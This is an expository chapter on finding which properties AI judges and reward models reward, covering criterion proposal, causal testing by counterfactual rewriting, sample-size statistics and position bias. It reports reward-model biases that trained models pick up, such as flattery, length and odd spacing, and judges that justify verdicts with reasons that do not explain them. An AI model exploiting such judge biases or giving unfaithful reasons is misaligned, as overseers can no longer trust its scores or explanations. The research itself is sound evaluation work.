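# Proposing Candidate Criteria from Pairs of Judged Texts Before Testing Them Causally

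## Why candidate criteria must be proposed before a causal test

A judge is a model that evaluates text. Some judges are ordinary language models prompted to say which of two answers to a prompt is better. Others are reward models, language models modified to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. Developers use judges to compare systems and select data, and they use reward models in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's 2025 book of the same name, a reward model learns to imitate human choices and then scores a second model's answers. Training pushes the second model towards higher scores, so it tends to pick up whatever the judge happens to reward. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) lists flattery and overlong answers among the results.

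So it matters what a judge responds to. The data for finding out are judgement pairs, each consisting of two texts that answer the same prompt and a record of which one the judge preferred. In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" One answer reads, "1. Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar. 2. Bring it to the boil, then leave it for an hour. 3. Pour it out and rinse twice." The other reads, "Vinegar works well for this. Just boil some with water, let it sit for a while and rinse the kettle out. Good luck!" The judge prefers the answer with the numbers.

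With a reward model, the record comes from comparing two scores. The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that the judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward. Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Only the gap counts: add ten to every reward and no preference changes. A single reward, as Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, has no clear meaning outside such a comparison.

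The first kettle answer differs from the other in several ways that could explain why it won: it gives numbered steps, names quantities and a time, is a few words longer, and leaves out the "Good luck!" A criterion is a property of a text, stated in words, that may affect the judge's preference. Each of these differences is only a candidate criterion until someone tests it.

### What a causal test asks

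A causal test of "gives numbered steps" needs, for each of many prompts, two versions of one answer. Both have the same content in nearly the same words, but one sets it out in numbered steps and the other in running text. The judge scores both versions, and the experimenter subtracts and averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\ y \text{ with } A) - R(x,\ y \text{ without } A)\big]$$

This quantity is the average, over prompts $x$ and answers $y$, of the reward for the answer with property $A$ minus the reward for the same answer without it. A positive result means that adding the property raises the reward on average. Zero means no average effect, though the property may still raise the reward on some prompts and lower it on others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this quantity the average treatment effect in *RATE*, using a standard term from causal inference.

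When a language model judge only chooses between two versions of a text, there are no scores to subtract, so Wang and colleagues record 1 if it picks the version with the property, 0 if it picks the version without it, and 0.5 for a tie. The average is a win rate, and 0.5 means the judge has no preference on average.

The definition needs the words "the same answer" because without them, one would compare the average reward of texts that have the property with that of texts that lack it, and those two groups usually differ in other ways too. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the negative texts also contain more typos. In an invented case, a reward model subtracts one point for typos and ignores sentiment, and typos appear in 80% of negative texts and 20% of positive ones. Negative texts then average −0.8 and positive texts −0.2, so positive sentiment appears to add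 0.6 points when its causal effect is zero. Collecting more texts would not remove this error, because it comes from the correlation between sentiment and typos.

In practice, the two versions come from a counterfactual rewrite, in which a language model edits a text to change one property while keeping everything else as close as possible to the original. Models do this imperfectly, but the more basic difficulty is that the property must be proposed before the text can be rewritten.

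### The limits of a predefined list

The experimenter has to write $A$ into the rewriter's instructions (for example, "put this into numbered steps and change nothing else") and then check that the rewrite has $A$. Without a named property, there is no instruction to give and nothing to average, so someone has to propose $A$ before the formula can estimate its effect.

Most research on judges takes its candidate criteria from a list. Jiang and colleagues start from fifteen attributes fixed in advance, such as clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, and *RATE* estimates the effect of attributes that the experimenter has named. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges on twelve biases, including length, authority, gender and position. It gives GPT-3.5-Turbo an overall susceptibility score of 35.2 and Claude-3.7-Sonnet a score of 10.2, but these scores cover only the twelve biases,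 so Claude-3.7-Sonnet could still strongly prefer some property that was not tested. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), writing about human preferences in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, argue that specifying features beforehand constrains what one can discover. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) make the same complaint about studies of language-model judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*.

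Lists of suspected biases seem to leave out a lot. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that then topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, often gave an answer a higher score after a rewriter had put extra spaces between its words. Triple spacing is unlikely to be on anyone's list. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) started an automated search from seven known biases and reported between 14 and 48 validated ones, depending on the judge, including a preference for information that seems new or unusual. That count is generous, since a bias passed if adding it to the wrong answers raised the judge's error rate at all, but seven is probably too few even if the count is heavily discounted.

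He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RewardExplainer* that predefined attributes can also be too coarse. For example, a test may show that the judge rewards "clarity", but not whether the judge is responding to numbered steps, short sentences or headings.

A list drawn up beforehand lets researchers compare two judges on the same twelve biases, and they can't change it to fit the results. It is probably the better tool for checking a known worry. But no list can cover every property a text might have, and each new entry requires another batch of rewrites. The alternative is to draw candidates from the judge's own decisions. A proposer, meaning the model or procedure that suggests candidate criteria, examines judgement pairs and lists properties that seem to separate the preferred texts from the others. However, in a trial with planted biases, Wang and colleagues found that their proposer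 could only suggest properties that at least some of the sampled texts already had.

### A label records a choice and not its reason

Judgement pairs come without reasons, so criteria can't be read directly from them. The label on the kettle pair records only whether the first or second answer was chosen, and all the differences between the two answers fit that label equally well.

More pairs help distinguish two candidate criteria only if the criteria predict different choices in some of those pairs. Suppose the answer with numbered steps is also the longer one in every pair. Then "select the answer with numbered steps" and "select the longer answer" make identical predictions, and even a thousand such pairs cannot distinguish them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) concede this about their own method in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which compresses preference data into a short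 list of principles (criteria written as instructions). Several different lists can explain the same labels equally well, and a good fit does not establish that the people who chose followed any of them.

A judge's stated reasons can suggest candidate criteria, but they are not evidence that the judge used those criteria. A reward model gives no reasons, only a score. Movva and colleagues observe that it can accurately predict which answer will win without giving any insight into why. A language model will give a reason on request, but that reason is also generated text and may not explain the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which is about judges that rationalise their verdicts, describes work by Wu and Aji in which language models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the surface form. Humans also describe their own reasoning badly,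 according to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whom Movva and colleagues cite.

### Plausible, predictive, causal

A criterion is plausible if it sounds right to someone who has read the pairs. It is predictive if it can be used to forecast the judge's choices on held-out pairs, which were not used to propose or select it. It is causal if changing only the property it describes changes the judgement, so that the average effect in the formula above is not zero.

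A plausible criterion can fail to predict a judge's choices. Someone might read twenty pairs of household advice that a judge has compared and propose the criterion "warns the reader about safety", because several of the winning answers contain a warning and a sensible judge ought to like one. On two hundred new pairs, the answer with the warning might still lose about as often as it wins.

The criterion "opens with a command", as in "Fill the kettle" or "Unplug the iron", is predictive without being causal. It predicts the winner well on new pairs, but the answers that open with a command are mostly the ones set out in numbered steps. When a rewriter changes only the opening, from "You'll want to fill the kettle" to "Fill the kettle", the score doesn't change.

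A third candidate is "states how long each stage takes". It predicts well, and when the rewriter replaces "for a while" with "for an hour", the score rises across many prompts. The criterion is therefore causal, and there is no stricter test it needs to pass. A causal criterion need not be sensible, however, since even triple spacing is one if the judge rewards it.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how large the gap between prediction and causation can be in practice. They had GPT-4o propose three criteria for each of 300 pairs of answers scored by a reward model. The criteria predicted the reward model's actual preference about 75% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the answers to test whether adding the property to the lower-scoring answer raised its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered it. Only about 36% of the criteria passed both tests. Two other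 reward models gave similar gaps, 79% against 35% and 77% against 38%. Some criteria may have failed because the rewrites were clumsy. The 75% figure also overstates how well the criteria predict preferences, because each one only had to predict the pair for which GPT-4o had written it, which is much easier than predicting new pairs.

The three standards rise in difficulty, but a criterion can meet a harder one and still fail an easier one. Wang and colleagues found no triple spacing in the original answers they checked for it, so "puts triple spaces between words" could not have predicted any choice among them. The effect appeared only when answers were rewritten. A screen for predictive power will discard criteria like this one.

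### The order of work

In outline, the researchers first choose pairs of judged texts that differ in informative ways. A proposer generates candidate criteria from those pairs, and the researchers screen the candidates on held-out data. They then test the remaining criteria with counterfactual rewriting and revise some of them based on the results.

The main reason to screen criteria before rewriting texts is that screening takes less computation. A model only has to read existing pairs and mark which text has more of the property, and Findeis and colleagues have one model check a pair against many principles in a single call. Rewriting requires a new text for every combination of criterion and answer, and a new judgement of each text. Screening can be skipped, however. Wang and colleagues go straight from proposal to rewriting on small batches of 16 or 32 prompts, have a language model vary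 the most promising candidates, and confirm the remaining ones on held-out prompts. This takes more computation per candidate but keeps rare properties under consideration.

"Gives numbered steps" is a good running example because anyone can see whether a text has it, and a rewriter can add or remove it with little change to the content. Similar criteria have also turned up in real judges. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists when the prompt asked for a how-to guide but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts, so a sensible revision might add "when the user asks how to do something". Findeis and colleagues tested a principle about numbered list format. In a study by He and colleagues, another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, favoured explanations that break a process into ordered stages. These last two properties differ slightly, since a text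 can put its stages in order with "first" and "then" and no numerals. Before anyone rewrites a text, the criterion must therefore specify which one to change.

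## Choosing the pairs of texts

Suppose a researcher collects 400 judgement pairs about household jobs, and both answers in every pair are written as numbered steps. The judge may strongly prefer numbered steps, but the labels can't show this because every winner and every loser has them. A proposer might still name the criterion because judges are known to like lists, but that would be a guess that these pairs could neither support nor refute. No method can discover a criterion from pairs whose texts never differ on it, so the choice of pairs limits what a study can find.

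### What varies and what wins

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the features that differ between the two texts in a pair, from expressed preferences, the features that predict the label. If, in a third of the pairs, exactly one answer has numbered steps, then numbered steps are a measurable preference of that dataset. They are an expressed preference only if answers with steps win noticeably more or less often than their rivals. Despite the name, measurable preferences depend only on the texts, so researchers can list them before paying for any judgements. Movva and colleagues do so with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each pair by a handful of recurring differences.

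In PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of human choices, participants had the same instruction, to start conversations about values with a chatbot. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, which wrote independently at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which had to write several at once that represented "diverse values". PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. For example, when asked about abortion, one model gives substantive information and another declines. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies, for instance between concrete steps and advice about mindset. PRISM would therefore be useful for learning whether a judge favors refusals, but would reveal little about how it rates mindset advice.

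The two datasets also differ in their participants and prompts, so this comparison alone can't prove that sampling made the difference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) kept the prompts fixed. It measured how often a set of four answers included at least one that leaned towards traditional values, and how often at least one leaned towards survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). With independent sampling, the averages were 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. When the prompt asked for four answers with diverse values, they rose to 60% and 53%. Changing the temperature did not have the same effect, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

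In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues had an automatic judge label answers to PRISM's prompts according to one known value at a time, and then trained models on the labels. The labels contained a preference by design, yet models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers hardly learned it, even when the answers came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on one model's deliberately varied answers beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. But asking for diverse values mostly produces variety in values, so a researcher who doesn't already suspect a particular criterion should probably mix several ways of generating answers.

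A property must also vary often enough for the proposer to notice it. Wang and colleagues planted preferences in a reward model by raising the score of every answer with a certain attribute, such as opening with "Sure" or containing a list, and adding random noise. They then checked whether their proposer, a language model that reads sampled answers and their scores, named the attribute. It succeeded most often when the attribute was neither rare nor nearly universal among the answers. Each success rate comes from only ten runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rate. Seven successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. In a separate trial with the "Sure" attribute, the proposer could still name it when the noise was much larger than the planted bonus, apparently because it was listing some attributes that varied among the answers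 whether or not they went with higher scores.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar hump. If a share $q$ of all answers has a property, and the two answers in a pair are independent draws, they differ on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. That is 50% when half the answers have the property, and 9.5% when 5% or 95% do. Real pairs often differ less than this, because both answers respond to the same prompt, and the prompt affects whether they have the property. For example, if half the prompts are how-to questions, and all answers to those prompts and no others have numbered steps, then half of all answers have steps but no pair differs.

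### How many pairs are enough

If the texts differ on a criterion in 5% of 400 pairs, only 20 pairs carry information about that criterion. A figure of 5% is realistic. Among the features that Movva and colleagues highlight, refusals have a prevalence of 16% in the Chatbot Arena data, and substantive answers to questions about abortion have a prevalence of 4% in PRISM.

Suppose the criterion agrees with the judge on 15 of the 20. If the property had no connection with the judge's choices, each pair would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided in either direction would be

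$$p = 2\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.041$$

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a proposer may suggest 100 candidates, and if all of them were worthless, about four would still do this well by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, which lowers it to 0.0005. Agreement on 17 of 20 pairs then fails (p = 0.0026), while agreement on 18 passes (p = 0.0004).

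The correction also rejects good criteria. A criterion that truly points to the winner three times in four has only about a 9% chance of reaching 18 out of 20. The table shows the same calculation for larger and smaller collections, always with a property that differs in 5% of pairs.

| Pairs collected | Informative pairs | Agreements needed, one candidate | Agreements needed, 100 candidates | Chance that a 75%-accurate criterion passes among 100 |
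|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 3% |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 18 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 33 | 38 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 61 | 68 | about 95% |

When 100 candidates are tested, a candidate with fewer than 12 informative pairs fails the test even if it matches the judge's choice in all of them. A study of 400 pairs that finds no rare criteria therefore doesn't show that the judge has none. Merging candidates that mean the same thing before testing helps a little, but collecting pairs that differ more often on the candidate criteria helps much more.

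### Natural pairs or near-identical ones

Natural pairs, meaning two answers as models wrote them, differ in the most ways, so they suggest the most candidate criteria. They also leave the most rival explanations for the preference. *RightDiff* (2026), which describes a method for training judges to find the decisive differences, notes that two answers may differ in length, formatting, accuracy and reasoning, while the preference depends on only a few differences. Near-identical pairs leave fewer rival explanations. Counterfactual rewrites produce the most closely matched pairs, but they require a property to be named first, so they can't be used for the initial discovery.

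Similar texts also tend to get unreliable labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a trade-off in reward-model training, where obviously bad losing answers may teach only coarse preferences, while pairs that are too similar may have noisy labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons. After the models revised each summary to close to a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won only 57%, so matching lengths removed most of the effect of length as a rival explanation for the judges' choices. But when the researchers showed the matched summaries in both orders, the judges picked the same position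 twice, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when two texts are close in quality. This is plausible, but the reversed pairs were hardly more similar than the others, and all the pairs were close paraphrases, so we can't tell from these data whether reversals are rarer among dissimilar texts. For a first round of proposals, natural pairs of roughly equal length seem the best compromise, unless length is itself a suspected criterion.

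### Random pairs or contentious ones

In many random pairs one answer is plainly better, and every judge picks it. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look instead for the pairs on which two reward models, A and B, disagree most. They rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and compute

$$D = \Big|\big[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)\big]-\big[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

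where $s_A(y_1)$ is model A's rescaled score for text $y_1$. If A puts $y_1$ ahead by 0.4 and B puts $y_2$ ahead by 0.3, $D$ is 0.7. It can also be large when both models prefer the same text, one by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, so a researcher who wants opposite choices should require opposite signs as well.

Luo and colleagues applied this to ten reward models, took the ten most contentious pairs for every two models, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which text was better. The reward models agreed with Claude on between 24.9% and 91.6% of their contentious pairs. Skywork-V2-8B had the lowest rate, despite leading on RewardBench 2. When two models choose opposite texts, Claude must agree with exactly one of them, so the ten rates have to average about 50%, and they do. The 24.9% therefore measures how Skywork-V2-8B compares with the other models on hard cases, not how often it errs on ordinary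 ones.

Contentious pairs suit a researcher who wants to know what one judge rewards and a more trusted judge does not. They are a poor basis for a complete account of a judge's preferences, because a preference that both judges share will rarely decide such a pair. The sensible approach is to propose criteria from selected pairs and measure them on random ones. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, did this for two groups of texts. Their proposer, GPT-3, could take only five texts from each group at a time, and random texts might not have shown the difference. So they trained a classifier to tell the groups apart and included its most confidently classified texts in the prompts. They then checked every proposal on 400 random pairs.

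### Which prompts to include

A judge's preferences can depend on what the user asked. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B preferred lists in how-to guides on 64 how-to prompts, but on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, bold type was the only one of seven formatting features that it favoured. A broad average can easily hide such an effect. If how-to questions make up 5% of a mixture, a list that gains a full point on them and nothing elsewhere gains 0.05 points on average. The researchers therefore searched one topic at a time, on 20 topics with synthetic prompts. However, synthetic prompts may not resemble what users really ask, and each topic needs enough pairs of its own.

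Narrow data can also give a different impression of the judge's overall behaviour. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agreed with human choices about 70% of the time on a broad mixture, but only about 30% of the time on Reddit threads about academic and legal questions. Because 30% is below the 50% expected by chance, anyone reusing the Reddit data should look at some raw pairs before trusting a criterion drawn from them. Part of the gap seems specific to Reddit, since its users gave high ratings to automatic replies that point to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. Broad prompts are better for finding a judge's general tendencies, and narrow prompts are better when the judge has a known task, such as grading legal advice.

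Wedgwood and colleagues remove questions with one correct answer, as do Movva and colleagues. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 23?" and one answer gives 391 and the other 381, a competent judge will choose 391 however else the texts differ. Wedgwood and colleagues filter out such prompts by using a language model to classify whether a good reply calls for subjective judgement or a verifiable fact. However, only questions with correct answers can show whether a judge accepts a wrong answer because it is well laid out, which is among the more important things to know about a judge. A researcher who wants to test this should analyse those questions separately and record whether each answer is correct.

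### The order of the two texts

A reward model scores each text separately, so order can't affect the scores. A language model that reads two texts in one prompt may favour whichever comes first, or last, and this position bias is often large. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that when the order of the texts was swapped, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and each did so in at least 24%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

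The minimum precaution is to randomise the order of the texts, so that none of their properties correlates with position. This keeps position bias from producing false criteria, but the bias still adds noise to the verdicts. Wedgwood and colleagues randomised the order, and the second text still won 53.1% of the time with GPT-5.1, 52.1% with Gemini 3 Flash and 61.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If content alone had decided, the share would be close to 50%. Claude's excess of 11.2 points means that position decided at least 22% of its verdicts, because the second text would have won half of those anyway. With that much noise, a criterion that correctly predicts 75% of the verdicts decided by content will match only about 69% of all verdicts.

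A better precaution is to show every pair in both orders. The usual rule, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to accept a verdict that stays the same in both orders and record a tie otherwise. This doubles the number of calls and can greatly reduce the number of usable pairs. At the 53% reversal rate from the summaries, only 188 of 400 pairs would keep a verdict. A criterion that differs in 5% of those would have about nine informative pairs, too few to pass among 100 candidates. Ties can still be useful, and Movva and colleagues keep them for finding measurable preferences, leaving them out only when predicting labels.

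Zarei and colleagues found that the position a judge favours can change with the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Subtracting a fixed bonus for each judge's favoured position is therefore unreliable, though it would take less computation than swapping the texts. The researchers cut order disagreement by 44% to 65% by allowing the verdict "equal" and making the judge reflect on one criterion at a time. That remedy is risky for a study of an existing judge because, unlike swapping, it changes the judge's instructions, which may change its preferences.

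The annotator, the model that marks which text better fits a criterion, is also sensitive to the order of the texts. Zhong and colleagues asked their annotator about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so that a "yes" to both counted as one half.

### Separate data for proposing, selecting and testing

The pairs that suggested a criterion can't also confirm it, because a proposer that has read a pair can always find something to fit its label. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the data, using one part for discovery and the other for estimation, to simulate a fresh experiment. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, adapt this to language models that propose differences between two groups of texts. In their method, researchers publicly archive the proposals before opening the held-out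 texts, and a person then scores those texts without seeing the group labels. The archive preserves language model output that may be hard to reproduce, and it stops anyone from quietly rewording a criterion after seeing the results.

Splitting the pairs into two parts is enough if the researchers test and report every proposal. If they use held-out pairs to pick the best few, they need a third part, because some candidates will score well by luck. Among 100 worthless criteria with 20 informative pairs each, the best will usually agree with the judge at least 15 times, an apparent accuracy of 75%. Wang and colleagues used three parts. Seventeen candidates passed on the validation data, with a Bonferroni correction, and ten of those passed on the test data. The final test was also stricter, so luck on the validation data may not explain all seven failures.

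A final set can also reduce the number of agreements a candidate needs, because fewer candidates are tested on it. If only four reach it, the corrected threshold is 0.0125 and 16 agreements out of 20 are enough, whereas 100 candidates would have required 18. The split should be by prompt rather than by pair, because two pairs that answer the same question often share peculiarities.

### Properties that always occur together

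No split and no sample size helps when two properties never come apart, as when the answer with numbered steps is also the longer one in every pair. To see why, let $z_1$ be +1 if the first text has the numbered steps, −1 if the second has them and 0 if neither or both do, and let $z_2$ record in the same way which text is longer. A common analysis models the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the first text wins, as

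$$\beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2$$

where each $\beta$ is the weight of a property. If texts without a difference in steps are also equally long, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same value $z$ in every pair, and the expression becomes $(\beta_1+\beta_2)z$. The data can fix the sum of the weights but not the weights. A judge that cares only about steps (1 and 0), one that cares only about length (0 and 1), and one that loves steps and dislikes length (3 and −2) would produce the same labels.

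A language model that reads the pairs has the same problem as regression. The two columns are still identical, so if it proposes "numbered steps" over "longer", the choice comes from its prior assumptions and not from the judge's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues met a milder case when they graded their system's descriptions against human ones, where "people needs shelter" was highly correlated with "there is an earthquake" but meant something else. When two properties have different values in only eight of 400 pairs, only those eight provide evidence about which property matters.

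The only solution is to use different pairs. A researcher can ask the generating model for long answers in running text and short ones in numbered steps, and have the judge compare them.

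## Asking a language model what separates the texts

The most direct way to get candidate criteria is to show a language model some judgement pairs, tell it which text the judge preferred in each, and ask what the preferred texts have in common. The model returns a list of statements, most of which will sound right. The researchers merge statements that mean the same thing, and an annotator checks each remaining one on many more pairs than the model read. Proposing criteria takes minutes. Most of the work is checking them and wording the request so that an annotator can check the answers.

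### A proposer and a verifier

This design comes from the 2022 study by Zhong and colleagues, who wanted short descriptions of how two groups of texts differ. GPT-3 read 30 small sets of texts, most of which the classifier mentioned earlier had helped pick. For each set, it completed the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1" twice, producing 60 candidates. A second model, the verifier, ranked the candidates by how well they separated the groups in the 400 random pairs, and the system kept the best five. The verifier can read as many pairs as the budget allows because it reads them one at a time, while the proposer has to read all its texts at once.

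They tried the system on 54 classification datasets for which people had already described the positive class. A dataset counted as a success if one of the system's five descriptions matched or nearly matched a human one.

| Proposer | Verifier ranks the candidates | Successes out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, no extra training | No | 4 (7%) |
| 13 billion parameters, no extra training | Yes | 17 (31%) |
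| 13 billion parameters, trained on 302 example descriptions | Yes | 33 (61%) |
| 175 billion parameters, trained on the same examples | Yes | 41 (76%) |

Adding the verifier more than quadrupled the success rate without any change to the proposer.

Some of the system's descriptions that were counted as failures were better than the human ones. Several research groups had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries of films. When the researchers reread the paper that introduced SUBJ, they found that its makers had collected the sentences from those two sources. Someone studying a judge would hope for results like this, in which the proposer names what the labels track even when everyone assumes they track something else. On a spam dataset, the system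 proposed that spam contains more hyperlinks. The researchers took ten of their own messages with links, and a classifier trained on that dataset marked all ten as spam. When they deleted the links, it marked none as spam. The sample is tiny, but the example includes every step from a proposed difference to a causal test.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the proposer a statement of what the user wanted to know. The paper tested this on 300 synthetic problems in which two collections of texts differed in two ways, only one of them relevant to the user's goal. For example, one collection was mostly about sport and written in English, the other was mostly about art and written in French, and the user had asked about topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system solved 27% of the problems with both the goal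 and a verifier, 15% with only the verifier, 8% with only the goal, and 5% with neither. The verifier therefore helped even with a much stronger proposer, and it helped more than the goal did.

For real collections, which averaged about 17,000 texts, the researchers split the data in half. The proposer drew on one half, and the verifier estimated how often each candidate was true in each collection. The researchers then used a t-test, which checks whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would produce, to remove every candidate with a p-value above 0.001. They ran this test on the proposer's half and reserved the other half for human checks. Reusing the proposer's half is less circular than it sounds, because most of its texts had never appeared in a prompt.

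The human checks exposed a different problem, which is that the verifier estimated larger differences between the collections than people did. The researchers picked 21 of the 3,296 surviving candidates by hand and spent about $1,500 on crowdworkers' opinions, which supported 13 of them. The verifier's estimate was larger than the crowdworkers' for all 13. On a scale where 1 means that a statement is true of every text in one collection and none in the other, the verifier's estimates average 0.29 and the crowdworkers' 0.12. For "Uses vivid imagery and metaphors", the verifier's estimate was 0.45 and the crowdworkers' was 0.09. The verifier's p-values were often extremely small, but they are evidence only that the verifier marked the two collections differently. A sensible precaution is to have people mark a hundred or so texts for each criterion that matters.

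### Revising the list on its own errors

The first list from a proposer tends to contain the obvious differences. One remedy is to find the pairs that the list gets wrong and ask the proposer again about those. HypoGeniC, the method in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), does this. Two of the paper's tasks have the same form as judgement pairs. One uses two headlines for the same article and asks which got more clicks, and the other uses two tweets by the same author on the same topic and asks which got more retweets.

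HypoGeniC keeps a bank of up to 20 candidates, each with a score. For every new training pair, the candidates with the highest scores each predict the winner, and the method updates their scores. If enough of them are wrong, the pair goes into a pool of errors. When the pool holds ten pairs, the proposer reads them and writes new candidates, which compete with the old ones for places in the bank. The score of candidate $i$ is

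$$r_i = a_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of its predictions that were right, $n_i$ is the number of pairs it has tried, $t$ is the number of training pairs so far, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a bonus for candidates with little evidence. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the method has gone through 100 pairs. A candidate that was right on 65% of 80 pairs scores 0.65 + 0.12 = 0.77. One that was right on 60% of only 10 pairs scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so the method will try it again before giving up on it.

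Revision raised accuracy by about 8 points on headlines and 7 on tweets, averaged over three language models. Most of that gain came from GPT-3.5-turbo, whose first lists did worse than chance (44% on headlines, against 63.7% after revision). Claude-2.1 and Mixtral gained between 0.6 and 4 points, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance on 300 test pairs, especially since Zhou and colleagues report the best result over all their settings. Revision clearly helps when the first list is bad, but there is little evidence that it improves a decent one.

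In the same experiments, accuracy depended heavily on which model applied the criteria. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a set of hypotheses for spotting fake hotel reviews. It was right 57.3% of the time when it applied them itself, while Claude-2.1 was right 75.3% of the time using the same hypotheses. A criterion that fails on the data may therefore be a good one that the annotator misread.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop to find out how two language models' answers differ. The proposer, GPT-4o, reads 20 pairs of answers, usually in batches of five, and describes axes such as tone, with "formal" at the low end and "friendly" at the high end. Two cheaper models then annotate every pair in both orders. The researchers drop an axis if it barely separates the two models, or if the annotators' agreement is below 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and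 1 is perfect agreement. They then show GPT-4o the pairs that the remaining axes misclassify and ask for new axes.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models, VibeCheck's ten best axes identified which model had written which answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten axes that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any data. But both sets predicted the user's preferred answer correctly about 61% of the time. This isn't surprising, because the loop selects axes that separate the models and goes back to pairs whose authorship it got wrong. To explain a judge's choices, it has to revisit the pairs where it mispredicted the winner.

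VibeCheck's results on model judgements should also be compared with a baseline that always picks the model the judge usually prefers. For maths solutions and news summaries, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together acted as the judge, and the axes predicted 73% of its choices on maths and 61% on summaries. But the judge preferred GPT-4o's solutions to Llama-405B's in 76% of the maths pairs, and one summariser to the other in 71% of the summary pairs, so the baseline would have done slightly better than the axes on maths and much better on summaries. The axes did beat the baseline on image captions, by 89% to 80%.

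Later work has mostly adapted HypoGeniC to new purposes. *HypoEval* (2025) uses the scored bank and the pool of errors to write rubrics for grading generated text, and adds hypotheses taken from published research. In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around what makes a good hypothesis. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) criticises earlier generators for relying on weak predictive measures and adds formal statistical tests.

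### What to put in the prompt

If a prompt contains only one judgement pair, the proposer can examine the pair in detail, but every difference between the two texts fits the label, so most of what it names will be peculiar to that pair. With more pairs, it has to find something they share, though Zhou and colleagues warn that models may not make good use of all the examples in one long prompt. A reasonable compromise is to use five to ten pairs per prompt and run many prompts with different random pairs. VibeCheck does roughly this and keeps the axes that come up most often. Keeping only the most frequent axes saves money but favours obvious properties, since a rare one may appear in only one batch, so it is better to keep the one-off suggestions whenever the budget allows.

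One refinement in the 2023 system is a bad idea for studying judges. Zhong and colleagues chose the texts in each prompt so that no single word was much more common on one side, to avoid trivial findings such as "uses the word 'hey'". For a judge, that kind of finding might be the important one, for example if a reward model gives higher scores to answers that open with "Sure".

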